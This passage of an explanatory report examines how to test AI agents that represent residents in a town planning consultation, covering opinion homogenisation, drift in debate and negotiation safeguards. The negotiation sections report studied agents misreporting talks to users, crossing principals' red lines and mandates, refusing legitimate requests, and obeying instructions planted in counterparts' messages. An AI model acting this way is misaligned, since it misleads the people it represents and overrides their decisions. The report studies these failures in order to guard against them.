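Small groups make this harder. Ten correct answers out of 20 could reflect a true accuracy anywhere from 30% to 70%, and the smallest group will often have the largest error by chance. To account for this, Qi and colleagues randomly shuffled the gender labels within each racial group 1,000 times and checked whether the worst error among the real subgroups was larger than among the shuffled ones. The town could shuffle the label "uses a disabled bay" among its 100 residents in the same way. With 14 wrong answers in all, a random group of 20 residents would almost never include ten of them, so chance is unlikely to explain this error.

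### Setting the pass mark

The town has to choose a pass mark before it sees any scores, or it will be tempted to choose one that its preferred system has already reached. The right mark depends mostly on what happens when the agent is wrong.

If the agent only drafts a response that Vera reads and approves before it goes to the council, a mistake takes her only a few minutes to correct, so the system just needs to do better than the majority answer and the demographic guess in the pooled test. If the agent submits opinions or ranks plans without her approval, the lower end of the system's interval should be above the best simple guess, including for every group large enough to test. In groups too small to test properly, residents should approve each response themselves.

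An agent allowed to make concessions also needs a separate test for red lines. The tester can invent plans that cross a resident's recorded red line, add tempting offers, and see whether the agent accepts. This takes none of the resident's time. But ten trials without a failure give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 26%. To show with the same confidence that agents fail in fewer than one case in 20, the town needs 59 trials in a row without a failure, spread over many residents. These trials can't detect a red line that the interview missed or recorded wrongly, so residents have to check the list themselves.

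The pass mark also has to be reachable. If residents match their own earlier answers only 82% of the time, an agent will rarely score 95%, so a town that required 95% would reject nearly every system it tried. The town could instead require agents to close half of the gap between the best simple guess and residents' own consistency, and more of it for decisions that are expensive to reverse. Moving a kerb costs much more than changing delivery hours, so an agent might pass on deliveries and fail on kerbs. Vera could then let it answer for her about deliveries and have it ask her about kerbs.

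## Checking whether agents make different citizens sound alike

Agents can give the council a false picture of the town even if each one is roughly right about its own citizen. In the earlier example, Colin and Marta were 30 parking spaces apart, but their agents' reports were only 18 apart. Accuracy scores for individual agents don't reveal this narrowing, because they record the size of each error but not whether it shifts the report toward the middle.

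Agents can make citizens sound alike for two main reasons. When an agent has no information about its citizen's view, it may give its model's usual answer, which is much the same for everyone. Agents can also drift toward one another, or toward the model's usual answer, as they talk. The town needs to know which problem it has, because a better interview might fix the first but won't necessarily stop Vera's agent from drifting in the third round of a discussion.

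### When the model fills the gaps

Agents still fill gaps when they have plenty of personal data. On 154 of 164 outcomes, the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested gave less varied answers than the people they imitated. On average, the twins' answers were also closer to the answers the same model gave with no personal information than to the people's answers.

Jang and colleagues found similar flattening within demographic groups. They gave questions from a Korean environmental survey to personas, invented citizens with detailed life stories. Some questions asked for a first and second choice from eight or nine options. Two real respondents of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 4% to 8% of the time, while two GPT-6 Sol personas did so 46% to 47% of the time. If agents behaved like this on Mill Street, the council might conclude that women in their seventies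 all want the same thing.

### Similar opinions on Habermolt

Low and colleagues looked for sameness in the opinions that agents had written on Habermolt. They used cosine similarity, for which software turns each text into a long list of numbers and compares the lists. Texts with nearly the same content score close to 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0. They averaged the scores of pairs of opinions from the same deliberation:

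| How the agent produced the opinion | Number of opinions | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 766 | 0.745 |
| Through an agent hosted outside Habermolt | 107 | 0.747 |
| After an interview on the topic | 33 | 0.649 |

In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". All but one of the agents had a memory that Low and colleagues call substantial, though the threshold was only 200 characters, or about two sentences. Opinions based on longer memories were, if anything, slightly more similar to the others, with a correlation of 0.15.

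The agents' instructions may explain some of the resemblance. Each agent was told to open with a clear claim, give its strongest reason next, and avoid hedging. But each was also told to say it had no clear position if the memory gave no clear signal, and at least 36 agents in that deliberation wrote something else.

The lower score after interviews is encouraging, but it comes from only 33 opinions. The users also chose whether to be interviewed. Those who did probably care more about the topic and may have more unusual views, which would make their opinions differ more whoever wrote them. Low and colleagues argue that the mix of users can't explain the whole gap, but they didn't assign users to interviews at random, so it might explain much of it. The three groups of opinions may also cover different topics, and some topics leave less room for disagreement.

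### What text similarity can miss

A score of 0.745 is hard to interpret without knowing how high distinct answers to the same question would score. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using language models' answers to everyday open-ended prompts. Answers to different prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11. Answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt reached 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Habermolt's 0.745 could therefore be close to what distinct opinions on one topic would score. The comparison is rough because scores depend on the software that computes them, but it is a reason to rely on the gap between 0.745 and 0.649 more than on either score alone.

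Similarity scores can also mislead about individual opinions. "The disabled bay outside number 12 must stay" and "The disabled bay outside number 12 must go" share almost every word, so they would probably score as near-duplicates. Two agents could express the same bland view in very different words and appear to disagree.

The town needs to know how similar the residents' own statements are before it can judge whether the agents' statements are too similar. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for a small pilot, but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. The town could avoid this problem by recording a short spoken answer from each resident at the start of the interview.

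### Drift during discussion

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) are usually cited for finding, in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, that agents drift toward their model's default view. They ran debates on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration between a Republican agent, a Democratic agent and a "default" agent told only that it was an American. After each round, the agents privately rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10. The default agent's position held steady while the partisan agents moved toward it, and they moved in the same direction when the default agent was absent. Pairs of Republican agents also became more moderate, whereas like-minded people often become more extreme when they talk together.

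To test the cause, Taubenfeld and colleagues further trained a model on 2,000 answers with a particular political slant. The agents' descriptions stayed the same, but their positions now moved toward that slant. The study used GPT-3.5 and smaller models. In a later study, *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the Republican agent again moved toward the neutral position, while the Democratic and neutral agents stayed fairly stable. Drift can therefore weaken one side of a disagreement much more than the other.

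Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, separated the pull of the other speaker from the pull of the model. Leaving out two smaller biases and the way all these effects fade over time, their equation for an agent's expected movement in one round is

movement = α(y − x) + β(b − x)

where x is the agent's position, y is the other agent's, and b is the position toward which the model pulls everyone on that topic. α and β are the strengths of the two pulls. Suppose positions on removing the kerbs run from −2 to +2. Vera's agent starts at −2, Marta's is at 0, and the model's pull is toward +1. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.3, Vera's agent moves by 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.3 points, to −0.7. Marta's agent accounts for only 0.4 of that. Even if Marta's agent agreed with Vera completely, Vera's agent would still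 move 0.9 points away from her.

Across six models and twelve topics, the model's pull alone explained more of the movement than any other factor, and most of the movement came in the first round or two. The other speaker's pull tended to be relatively stronger in the two more capable models, GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, partly because they moved little overall.

Recent models still differ greatly in how often their agents change sides during a discussion, and newer models aren't always steadier. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, had groups of ten agents, half committed supporters and half committed opponents, discuss subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. Without a discussion, every agent stayed on its side in all five models they tested. After the discussion, all the GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash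 agents were still on their side, as were 97% of the Claude Sonnet 5 agents and 90% of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents, but only 60% of the Claude Opus 5 agents.

GPT-4.1 instead made supporters of subsidies more extreme, moving their average from +0.67 to +0.91 on a scale from −1 to +1. That keeps the two camps apart but still misrepresents the people in them. The experiment covered two economic issues, with at most five runs per model. Every agent in a group used the same model, so the experiment can't show what would happen if residents' agents used different ones.

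### Comparing agents with a real deliberative poll

The 2017 South Korean deliberative poll mentioned earlier was about whether to resume or halt construction of the Shin-Kori 5 and 6 nuclear reactors. A panel of citizens studied the issue, then met for three days. Jang and colleagues gave each of their 498 agents one respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered before and after reading summaries of both sides' arguments, then discussed the question in groups of six for three rounds. In a second version, the agents wrote the same number of contributions but saw only their own. In a third, the researchers reminded each agent of its respondent's real first answer before the group discussion.

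The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side:

| | At the start | After information | After discussion | After writing alone | After discussion with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57 | 59 | 59 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47 | 41 | 44 | 46 | 51 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 70 | 63 | 45 | 48 | 53 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43 | 39 | 49 | 48 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 29 | 34 | 31 | 28 | 43 |
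| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51 | 35 | 37 | 46 | 52 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89 | 61 | 43 | 49 | 53 |

The panel favoured resuming construction throughout, but without the reminder all six sets of agents ended the discussion with a majority for halting it. The models correctly stated the real outcome when asked directly, and using a fictional name for the plant brought none of them more than two points closer to the panel. At the start, support ranged from 29% to 89% depending only on the model. If every resident of a town used the same assistant, the choice of model could affect the result more than anything the residents had said.

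The poll is a hard test for the agents because it is difficult to predict a person's views on nuclear power from five facts about them. The agents' three short rounds also lacked the experts and moderators of the real session. Some panel members' views changed despite the panel's steady percentages, as the share of undecided people fell from 36% to 3%. Jang and colleagues could compare only totals at the later stages because the organizers never released individual answers from those surveys.

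### Whether agents respond to one another

The agents that wrote alone ended within nine points of those that held a discussion, which fits the results of the debates Jang and colleagues ran between invented citizens. In those debates, merely answering the survey again changed some agents' answers but left the groups close to the even split they started with. Much of the movement therefore seems to come from writing about the issue, whether or not anyone replies.

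This complicates the result from Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues, who attribute the drift of committed agents to discussion. Their comparison agents neither read other people's statements nor wrote their own, so writing could account for some of the difference. Commitment probably matters too. Their agents were described as, for example, a climate scientist convinced that subsidies are a moral necessity, whereas most of the agents in Jang and colleagues' debates began without a reminder of their positions.

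Jang and colleagues also showed the Shin-Kori agents an argument against their position and changed only its label. With GPT-6 Sol, 93% of agents switched sides when the argument was labelled as coming from their own last turn, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. If agents give this much weight to what they appear to have said before, one careless sentence in an agent's first contribution could shape the rest of the discussion. Other agents have more influence in some settings. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that models followed their peers more closely than people did in a card-selection task.

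### Comparing the spread of answers

The simplest check on Mill Street is to ask residents and their agents the same numerical question and compare how much each group's answers vary. A budget works well because spending more on one thing leaves less for another. When Anthis and colleagues had agents representing simulated people write a policy in ordinary prose, all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. Results varied more when the agents divided a budget.

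Suppose six residents say, before their interviews, what percentage of the budget should go on parking, and their agents answer afterwards:

| | Resident's answer | Agent's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Marta | 10 | 25 |
| Two neighbours | 30 each | 33 each |
| Vera and another neighbour | 40 each | 37 each |
| Colin | 60 | 45 |
| Average | 35 | 35 |
| Standard deviation | 15 | 6 |

The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from their average. The residents' answers are 25, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 25 points away from 35. The squares of these distances average 225, so the standard deviation is the square root of 225, which is 15. The agents' answers are 10, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 10 points away, and the same calculation gives 6. The agents' average is exactly right, but their answers have only 6/15, or 40%, of the residents' spread.

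In this example, each agent's answer is 40% its resident's view and 60% a common answer of 35. Colin's view is 60, so his agent reports 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 35 = 45. If the common answer were 20, the agents' average would fall to 26, but their standard deviation would still be 6, so the town should check both the average and the standard deviation.

The agents' answers can have the right spread even when individual agents are wrong. If Colin's agent reported 10 and Marta's reported 60, and the others were accurate, the standard deviation would be 15. To catch such errors, the tester can plot each agent's answer against its resident's and fit a straight line. A slope near 1 means that residents who want more parking have agents that ask for correspondingly more. The slope is 0.4 in the table and negative if Colin's and Marta's answers are swapped.

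Six residents are too few for a real test. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve and the tester treats the two sets as independent, the 95% interval for the ratio of 0.4 runs from about 0.15 to 1.07, so the true spreads could be equal. With 30 residents, the interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.58. The tester can use the repeated questions from the held-out test to estimate how much of the residents' spread is just inconsistency, which a faithful agent needn't reproduce.

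The tester should repeat the comparison after the discussion. If the agents' standard deviation is already 6 in their opening statements, they are probably filling gaps in the interviews, and the town should improve the interviews. If it starts at 14 and falls to 6, they are drifting. To see whether the drift depends on the other agents, the tester can rerun the discussion with each agent seeing only its own contributions. For multiple-choice questions, the tester can compare how often two residents give the same answer with how often their agents do.

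### Picking a statement from a shuffled set

The other check tests whether residents can recognize their own agents' statements. Vera sees five statements in random order, one by her agent and four by other residents' agents, and picks the one that best expresses her view. If the agents have made everyone sound alike, she can only guess. If 30 residents all guessed, about six would pick correctly, and the chance of 11 or more doing so would be about 3%.

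The tester has to remove obvious clues first. If only one statement mentions a walking frame, Vera will pick it even if it gives up her parking bay. The other four statements should come from people whose own answers differ from hers, because if she can't tell her statement from that of someone who agrees with her, neither agent has made an error. She should also be able to answer "none of these" or "more than one". Neighbours need to consent to the use of their statements, even if their names are removed.

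Related experiments show how much style can interfere. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) had friends and colleagues of one of the researchers chat with him and with a language model imitating him, then guess which was which. They were right in 13 of 20 rounds, which can't be distinguished from chance. In the human version of the game, people relied on vocabulary, personality and biographical facts. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe an earlier test in which imitations fooled strangers far more easily than acquaintances, so council staff, who may not know Vera, shouldn't do the picking for her.

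Software can do a rough job of matching responses to people. In *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026), a program matched 49% of participants' real responses to the right person, 44% of their digital twins' responses, and 20% of those from an ordinary GPT model. But the program relied on language patterns, so it could miss an agent that sounds like a citizen but asks for something that citizen doesn't want.

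### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The most direct evidence is for interviews about the topic, although it consists of only the 33 opinions on Habermolt. The town can test these interviews better by having each agent write one statement from memory and another after interviewing its resident. Both sets of statements would represent the same residents, so self-selection couldn't explain a difference between them.

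Reminding agents of their citizens' positions works well against drift. In the debates between invented citizens, 40% to 50% of agents changed sides when nothing restated their starting position. With a one-line reminder in the first round, 0% to 27% did, depending on the model. Having the agent argue for its position in an opening statement was about equally effective. In the Shin-Kori test, at least 88% of the agents whose own answer contradicted the reminder ended up on the side it gave. Vera needs a representative that keeps to her position in this way and can bring her any argument that might persuade her, though the same behaviour would be a flaw in a simulation of people changing their minds.

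Those reminders were short labels, so the evidence for using a citizen's own words is more indirect. A quotation can't blend Vera's reason with the model's usual one, but the agent can still choose a poor quotation. Low and colleagues found that proposed common positions were two to three times as diverse when agents had to start from their user's specific viewpoint. However, the winning statements from these more diverse sets represented the group less well, which is a problem for the step that combines contributions.

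Asking agents to be original is less promising. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompts asking for unusual metaphors raised the measured diversity of the answers without clearly increasing the number of different ideas. An agent with such a prompt might describe Vera's parking bay more colourfully without being more accurate. Further training can hold an agent closer to an opinion, but Brockers and colleagues used 725 messages for each level of agreement on climate change, which is more than Vera has written about kerbs.

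There is only weak evidence that using different models would make agents' opinions less alike. The agents hosted outside Habermolt probably ran on a wider range of models, yet their opinions were just as similar. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers to each prompt from each of 25 models and found that the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models on average. They would all have come from one model if each model gave its own distinct answers. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would have come from about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. The models' answers therefore overlap considerably, but some differences between models remain.

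Mixing models can even improve the result of the spread check by adding differences that come from the models rather than the residents. If Colin's agent runs on a model that favours parking and Marta's runs on one that favours cycle lanes, their reports will differ whatever they said in their interviews. The tester should therefore also fit the line separately for each model's users, and give some residents' interviews to two models to check whether the reports agree.

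## Keeping a citizen's priorities intact in negotiation

In a negotiation, agents give things up on purpose, so a change of position isn't in itself a sign that an agent is misrepresenting the citizen, unlike in a discussion, where an agent can drift without getting anything in return. If Nadia's agent gives up ten parking spaces to get street lamps between the shops and the bus stop, it may be doing what she would do. Whether it is depends on how much the spaces and the lamps are worth to her, and agents often lose track of this while they bargain.

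### How automated negotiation works

Researchers have been writing programs that bargain since the 1990s. Such a program needs a list of issues, the matters that the parties have to settle, and a utility function, which gives every possible package of results a number for how good it is for one party. The usual function is a weighted sum:

U = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here w is the weight of an issue and v is the share of what the party wants that it gets on that issue, from 0 for the worst realistic result to 1 for the best. Nadia's interview produced weights of 50% for night-time safety, 30% for parking and 20% for loading bays. Suppose package A delivers 20%, 80% and 90% of what she wants on these issues, and package B delivers 80%, 50% and 40%. Package A is worth (0.5 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.52 to her, and package B is worth 0.63.

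A party's reservation value is the value of the worst deal it should accept. It depends on what happens if the talks fail. In the Mill Street case, the council would then choose a plan by itself. If that plan would probably be worth 0.45 to Nadia, her agent should refuse anything lower. Both packages meet this threshold, so the reservation value protects her from a terrible deal but not from a mediocre one.

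A concession is an offer that is worse for an agent's own side than its previous offer. Many programs concede on a schedule. Colin's agent may open at 40 parking spaces and go down to 25, so after a share s of the available time it could ask for

40 − 15 × sᵏ

spaces. With k = 1, it gives up spaces at a steady rate and asks for 32 or 33 at the halfway point. With k = 3, it still asks for 38 at that point and makes most of its concessions near the deadline. Holding out gets more from an opponent who gives way first, but it leaves little time to settle.

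When people care about different things, negotiating each issue separately misses deals that would be better for both of them. Suppose Marta wants the kerb space and the lighting money for the cycle lane, putting 80% of the weight on the space and 20% on the money. If the two agents meet halfway on both issues, the lamps cover half the street and 25 spaces remain. Leaving the loading bays aside, that plan is worth 0.40 to Nadia and 0.50 to Marta. If Nadia's agent accepts only 10 spaces in return for lamps along the whole street, the plan is worth 0.50 to Nadia and 0.80 to Marta.

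A deal is Pareto efficient if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. The trade between Nadia and Marta is efficient, but so is a plan that gives Marta everything, since any improvement for Nadia would leave Marta worse off. An efficient deal can therefore neglect Nadia's priorities.

### What the agent competitions taught about uncertain preferences

Since 2010, researchers have entered their programs in the International Automated Negotiating Agents Competition. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) describes the standard format. Each agent receives a private utility function that stays fixed, so it doesn't have to infer what its side wants. It then bargains with every other agent under a deadline. Success measures include the agent's own utility and social welfare, the sum of both sides' utilities.

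Real users may not be able to state their preferences so precisely, and the 2019 competition included agents built for uncertain preferences. Instead of a utility function, such an agent may get only a partial ranking of possible deals, which shows what somebody prefers but not by how much. Nadia's preference for package B over package A fits her weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, but it would also fit 90%, 5% and 5%. Suppose package C delivers 90% of what she wants on safety and 10% on each of the other issues. Under her real weights, C is worth 0.50, well below B. Under the alternative weights, C is worth 0.82 and B only 0.77.

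*Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* (2020) presents an agent that handles such uncertainty by estimating the user's preferences with a search algorithm. The Mill Street agent should treat any estimate like this as provisional. If two sets of weights both fit Nadia's answers but lead to different decisions about C, it should ask her about C.

These programs mostly exchange structured offers rather than arguments. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (2026), the organizers' report, describes a pilot contest between agents and people and a plan to bring language models into a league of that kind. A representative on Mill Street has to both calculate and argue, and language models are considerably better at arguing.

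### How priorities shift toward what is easy to trade

Agents can make precise offers about parking spaces and loading bays because these can be counted, but night-time safety can't be counted in the same way. Suppose Nadia's agent leaves safety out of its calculation because the proposals contain no figure for it. The agent then rescales the other two weights to sum to 100%, making parking 60% and loading bays 40%.

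| | Safety | Parking | Loading bays | Worth to Nadia | Agent's score without safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package A | 20% | 80% | 90% | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Package B | 80% | 50% | 40% | 0.63 | 0.46 |

The agent accepts package A, which is the wrong one. Package A wins by such a wide margin that nothing in the calculation would prompt the agent to ask her first, and the agent may well report that it got her 84% of what she wanted.

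A much smaller error would have the same effect. If the agent weights parking and loading bays in the right proportion to each other, it will choose package A whenever it gives safety less than about 39% of the total weight.

Language models can neglect priorities even when every issue is easy to measure. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, from the price to the warranty. Each agent had private, randomly assigned weights for how much each term mattered. The final price closely followed the first price proposed and had little to do with how much price mattered to either side. When the two sides wanted different options on features such as the model or the interior, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave up the model or interior they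 wanted got almost no extra money in return.

Sellers did worse when only their agent had a ranked list of the buyer's preferences. Their average utility fell from 0.45 to 0.40, and the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72. The models' written reasoning showed that they understood what the buyer wanted, but they used this knowledge mostly to accommodate the buyer. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) also finds failures when agents turn private goals into a joint plan. Cosentino and colleagues used two models from 2025, so the exact numbers are dated. But if an agent can know everyone's priorities and still bargain badly, interviewing Nadia well isn't enough to protect her priorities.

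### The pull toward agreement

Many agents also settle too readily. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* has agents schedule meetings and buy products for a user, and scores them on the share of the available gain they secure. The score is 1 if the user gets all of it and 0 if the other side does. All four models tested nearly always reached a deal, but their scores for purchases were close to 0. GPT-4.1 hardly bargained. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash took sensible steps in most purchases but still got poor prices. Telling GPT-5.4 to push harder for the user raised its score by 0.21 for meetings and 0.12 for purchases, but its results were still far from good.

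Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, blame the way companies train assistants to be open, agreeable and eager for consensus. These traits are pleasant in an assistant, but they lead a negotiator to reveal too much and concede too early. They trained a small model by rewarding it only for the deals it obtained, and its score in an adapted version of Microsoft's buying task rose from 0.17 to 0.84. This improvement fits their explanation, but it could also mean that the model had never learned to haggle.

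GPT-4.1 scored 0.80 in that adapted version, but close to zero in the original. The choice of opponents and the set-up evidently affect the score a great deal, so a benchmark score is weak evidence of how an agent would bargain on Mill Street.

Poor haggling may also be temporary, since GPT-5.5 scored 0.985 on the same task. But in a negotiation over five terms of a job contract, GPT-5.5 scored 0.590, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 0.588. Hua and colleagues score the job contract relative to a fair and efficient deal, so there may have been less room to improve. Still, Nadia's agent has to weigh several issues against one another, and better haggling over a single price doesn't show that it can.

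A generous limit can make an agent settle early. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models, all old by now, buy and sell real products on behalf of users. The buyers' agents were told to get the lowest possible price, but their discounts were up to nine percentage points smaller when the user had a larger budget. Part of this gap exists because a buyer with little money can't settle at a high price. But some agents with plenty to spend also revealed their budget when the seller asked, then paid more than the list price. Similarly, once Colin's agent knows that he could live with 25 spaces, it may settle for 25 without trying for more, or tell the others that 25 would do.

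### Weak commitment under pressure

Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, call it capitulation when an agent gives up its principal's stated position under social or time pressure. In their example, a woman selling a used car tells her agent that her minimum is $12,000. The buyer offers $11,500, take it or leave it, and says he has two other cars to see that afternoon. The agent accepts and adds that the seller seems "pretty motivated". On Mill Street, the pressure might be a message that the group will submit its plan at noon with or without Nadia.

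Some kinds of pressure work much better than others. Liu tested agents in the same consumer negotiations under seven pressure tactics. An agent succeeded if it reached a deal when an acceptable one existed, walked away when none did, and breached no duty to the client. Invented deadlines and invented legal limits made almost no difference to the success rate. Very low opening offers reduced it by 7 percentage points, stonewalling by 9, and instructions planted in the other side's messages by 12. A planted instruction might tell the agent that all AI representatives must confirm the client's passport number, and some agents did so.

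An agent told to stand firm can also become useless by refusing too much. Of the 13 models that Li and Shi tested, three failed in more than half of their trials, mostly because they refused legitimate requests. A prompt with seven loyalty rules didn't remove the trade-off between revealing too much and refusing too much. When Liu gave a small model the same kind of prompt, it breached fewer duties, but the share of cases in which it reached a deal fell from 59% to 26%. If Vera's agent refused to discuss delivery hours, it would protect her bay but contribute little else.

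### Red lines treated as prices

In a weighted sum, large enough gains elsewhere can outweigh any loss. Suppose Vera's agent counts the disabled bay outside her door as 0.30 of her total score. A plan that removes the bay but adds 0.35 through trees and a safer crossing will then score higher than one that only keeps the bay. The software should therefore discard every plan that crosses a citizen's red line before it scores the rest.

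Putting the limit in the agent's instructions is less reliable than checking the plan with an ordinary program. Zhu and colleagues told their buyers' agents to reject any deal over budget, but GPT-4.1 still exceeded the budget in 2.2% of cases, and the worst model did so in 11.8%. At the lower rate, about two residents in every hundred would get an outcome they had said they couldn't accept. Persuasion has no effect on a program that checks the plan against Vera's list, but the check only works if the plan states clearly what happens to the bay.

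Agents also make the opposite mistake and present a preference as a red line. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, agents did this in 17% of negotiations when they could consult a simulated user, and in 3% when they worked from written instructions. One user described a figure as a strong target rather than a minimum, and the agent told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable. If many agents on Mill Street did the same, the council couldn't tell a red line, such as Vera's bay, from a preference, such as Colin's fortieth parking space.

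### The Stanford legislature

For the Stanford class's vote-trading experiment, the instructors picked the three shareholder proposals that had divided the class most, according to *Training AI to Govern for Us*. Each of the thirty agents started with 100 tokens and could trade votes and make public statements. On each turn, the software showed every agent the history, the current count, the offers it had received and its remaining tokens. Once an agent accepted an offer, the software cast the promised vote even if the agent later chose differently.

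One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and used the tokens on the other two. The student was pleased and thought this trade reflected his preferences better than anything else the agent did. Another agent sold its vote on every proposal. The agent that opposed all of its student's preferences gave no clear reason, and nobody would make a deal with it. The student whose agent changed sides on her most important issue suspected she hadn't given it enough to defend her position under pressure.

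Agents also frequently paid other agents that were already voting their way. If 18 of the 30 agents already support a proposal, buying a promise from one of the 18 adds no support. A binding promise could still stop a rival from buying that vote later, but the agents didn't seem to be paying for that reason.

The trial can't show whether the agents bargained badly or were poorly briefed on their students' preferences. They had matched only 62% of their students' votes in the earlier test. If an agent's errors were independent, it would get all three votes wrong about 5% of the time (0.38³), so one or two of the thirty agents would have opposed all of their student's preferences even without negotiating. The binding deals are a clearer warning, because they made every mistake final within seconds. On Mill Street, a deal should stay provisional until residents have had time to object.

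### Telling an authorized concession from an unauthorized one

A supporter of these agents could reply that compromise is part of representation. If Nadia attended in person, she would give way on something, and an agent that never gives way will rarely get her anything. In Liu's tests, the other side walked out in 97% of cases when facing a simple program that never conceded. The program succeeded in only 13% of cases, mostly where no acceptable deal existed. Microsoft also acknowledges that pushing too hard can damage a relationship and that compromise is sometimes right, but its scoring gives an agent full marks for leaving the other side with the worst result that side could accept. Nadia has to go on living near Marta, so the town shouldn't simply choose the agent with the highest score.

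The reply is right about compromise, but it doesn't settle who decides what to give up. A concession is authorized if Nadia's current mandate lets the agent give up that particular thing on those terms, whether or not the bargain is good.

Suppose she lets her agent trade parking and loading bays freely, but requires it to ask before accepting a plan that leaves any of her route dark. The first draft has lamps along half the street, 40 parking spaces and one loading bay. Her agent then makes three concessions, and the software keeps a log of them:

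| Given up | Received | Worth to Nadia | Agent's reason | Authorized? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 parking spaces | Lamps on the other half of the street | 0.65 → 0.75 | Lighting matters more to her | Yes |
| The loading bay | Nothing | 0.75 → 0.65 | It helped the group agree | Yes |
| Lamps on a quarter of the street | 15 parking spaces | 0.65 → 0.675 | The total went up | No |

The first trade is the kind Nadia uses the agent for. The agent had the authority to give away the loading bay, but doing so for nothing was careless, much like the sellers' unrewarded concessions in the car experiment. Nadia can prevent a repeat by requiring the agent to get something in return. The last trade raised her total but broke her mandate, so the agent had to ask her first, even though she might have agreed.

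### Safeguards during the negotiation

The software should not produce a total until every weighted issue has a value. A rough value is much better than none. If the lighting in package B delivers somewhere between 60% and 90% of what Nadia wants, the package is worth between 0.53 and 0.68, which is more than package A's 0.52 even at the low end. If the ranges for two packages overlap, the agent can show her both lighting plans and ask which she prefers.

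An ordinary program should do this arithmetic. Cosentino and colleagues had the models name something to give and something to ask for before each offer. This made the trades look tidier, but the deals were no more efficient. Among agents that knew each other's preferences, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

The software should also record the offers itself instead of relying on the agent's account. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, agents misreported the negotiation to their user or left out an important alternative in 13% of runs. The rate was 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The agent has to supply the reason for each concession, but it may come up with a respectable one afterwards. Nadia should therefore look first at what she lost and what she got for it.

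Before the consultation opens, the town should test the agents against opponents that start with an extreme demand, refuse to compromise, threaten to leave, or hide instructions in their messages, and against a cooperative opponent for comparison. Some test cases should have no acceptable deal, as a tenth of Liu's did, to check that the agents leave without one. Others should contain only reasonable requests, to catch agents that refuse everything. *Loyal Agents* (2026) provides more than 10,000 test cases across 42 kinds of situation, but the town still needs cases about its own street, because an agent trained for one kind of negotiation may do worse in another. When Hua and colleagues trained their model to schedule meetings, it became worse at haggling over prices and job contracts.

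Liu's benchmark also has a useful two-threshold rule for when an agent must consult its principal. The agent may accept a deal that scores above the higher threshold, must refuse one below the lower threshold, and must ask about anything in between. If Nadia set hers at 0.60 and 0.45, her agent could accept package B, at 0.63, but would have to ask about package A, at 0.52. The agent that left out safety would score A at 0.84 and accept it without asking, so the thresholds work only if the score covers all her priorities. Her red lines and her duty-to-ask clause apply whatever the total score.

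The software should check the latest mandate when it accepts an agreement. In 30% of Liu's situations, the principal raised the lower limit during the negotiation, and 13% of the agreements reached afterwards met only the old limit. Liu also tried a guard, written in ordinary code, that checked binding steps. In a test on one small model, it stopped nearly all unauthorized agreements. It couldn't stop the agent from revealing the principal's limit in a message, which can do just as much harm. Against a scripted opponent that fully exploited the information, one sentence revealing the limit eliminated everything that a carefully designed program had gained above it.

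Asking the citizen doesn't always produce a better bargain. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, agents that could consult a user obtained payouts 13.7% higher on average, and about half of that gain came from the opening conversation. But they made no significant gain in the two games about dividing several kinds of goods, which are closer to Nadia's situation than haggling over one price. The stronger reason to ask her is that the decision is hers. If she is asleep after a night shift when the question arrives, her agent should keep its last authorized offer on the table and wait. If the deadline comes before she answers, it should decline the deal.

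## Giving citizens equal influence when their agents differ

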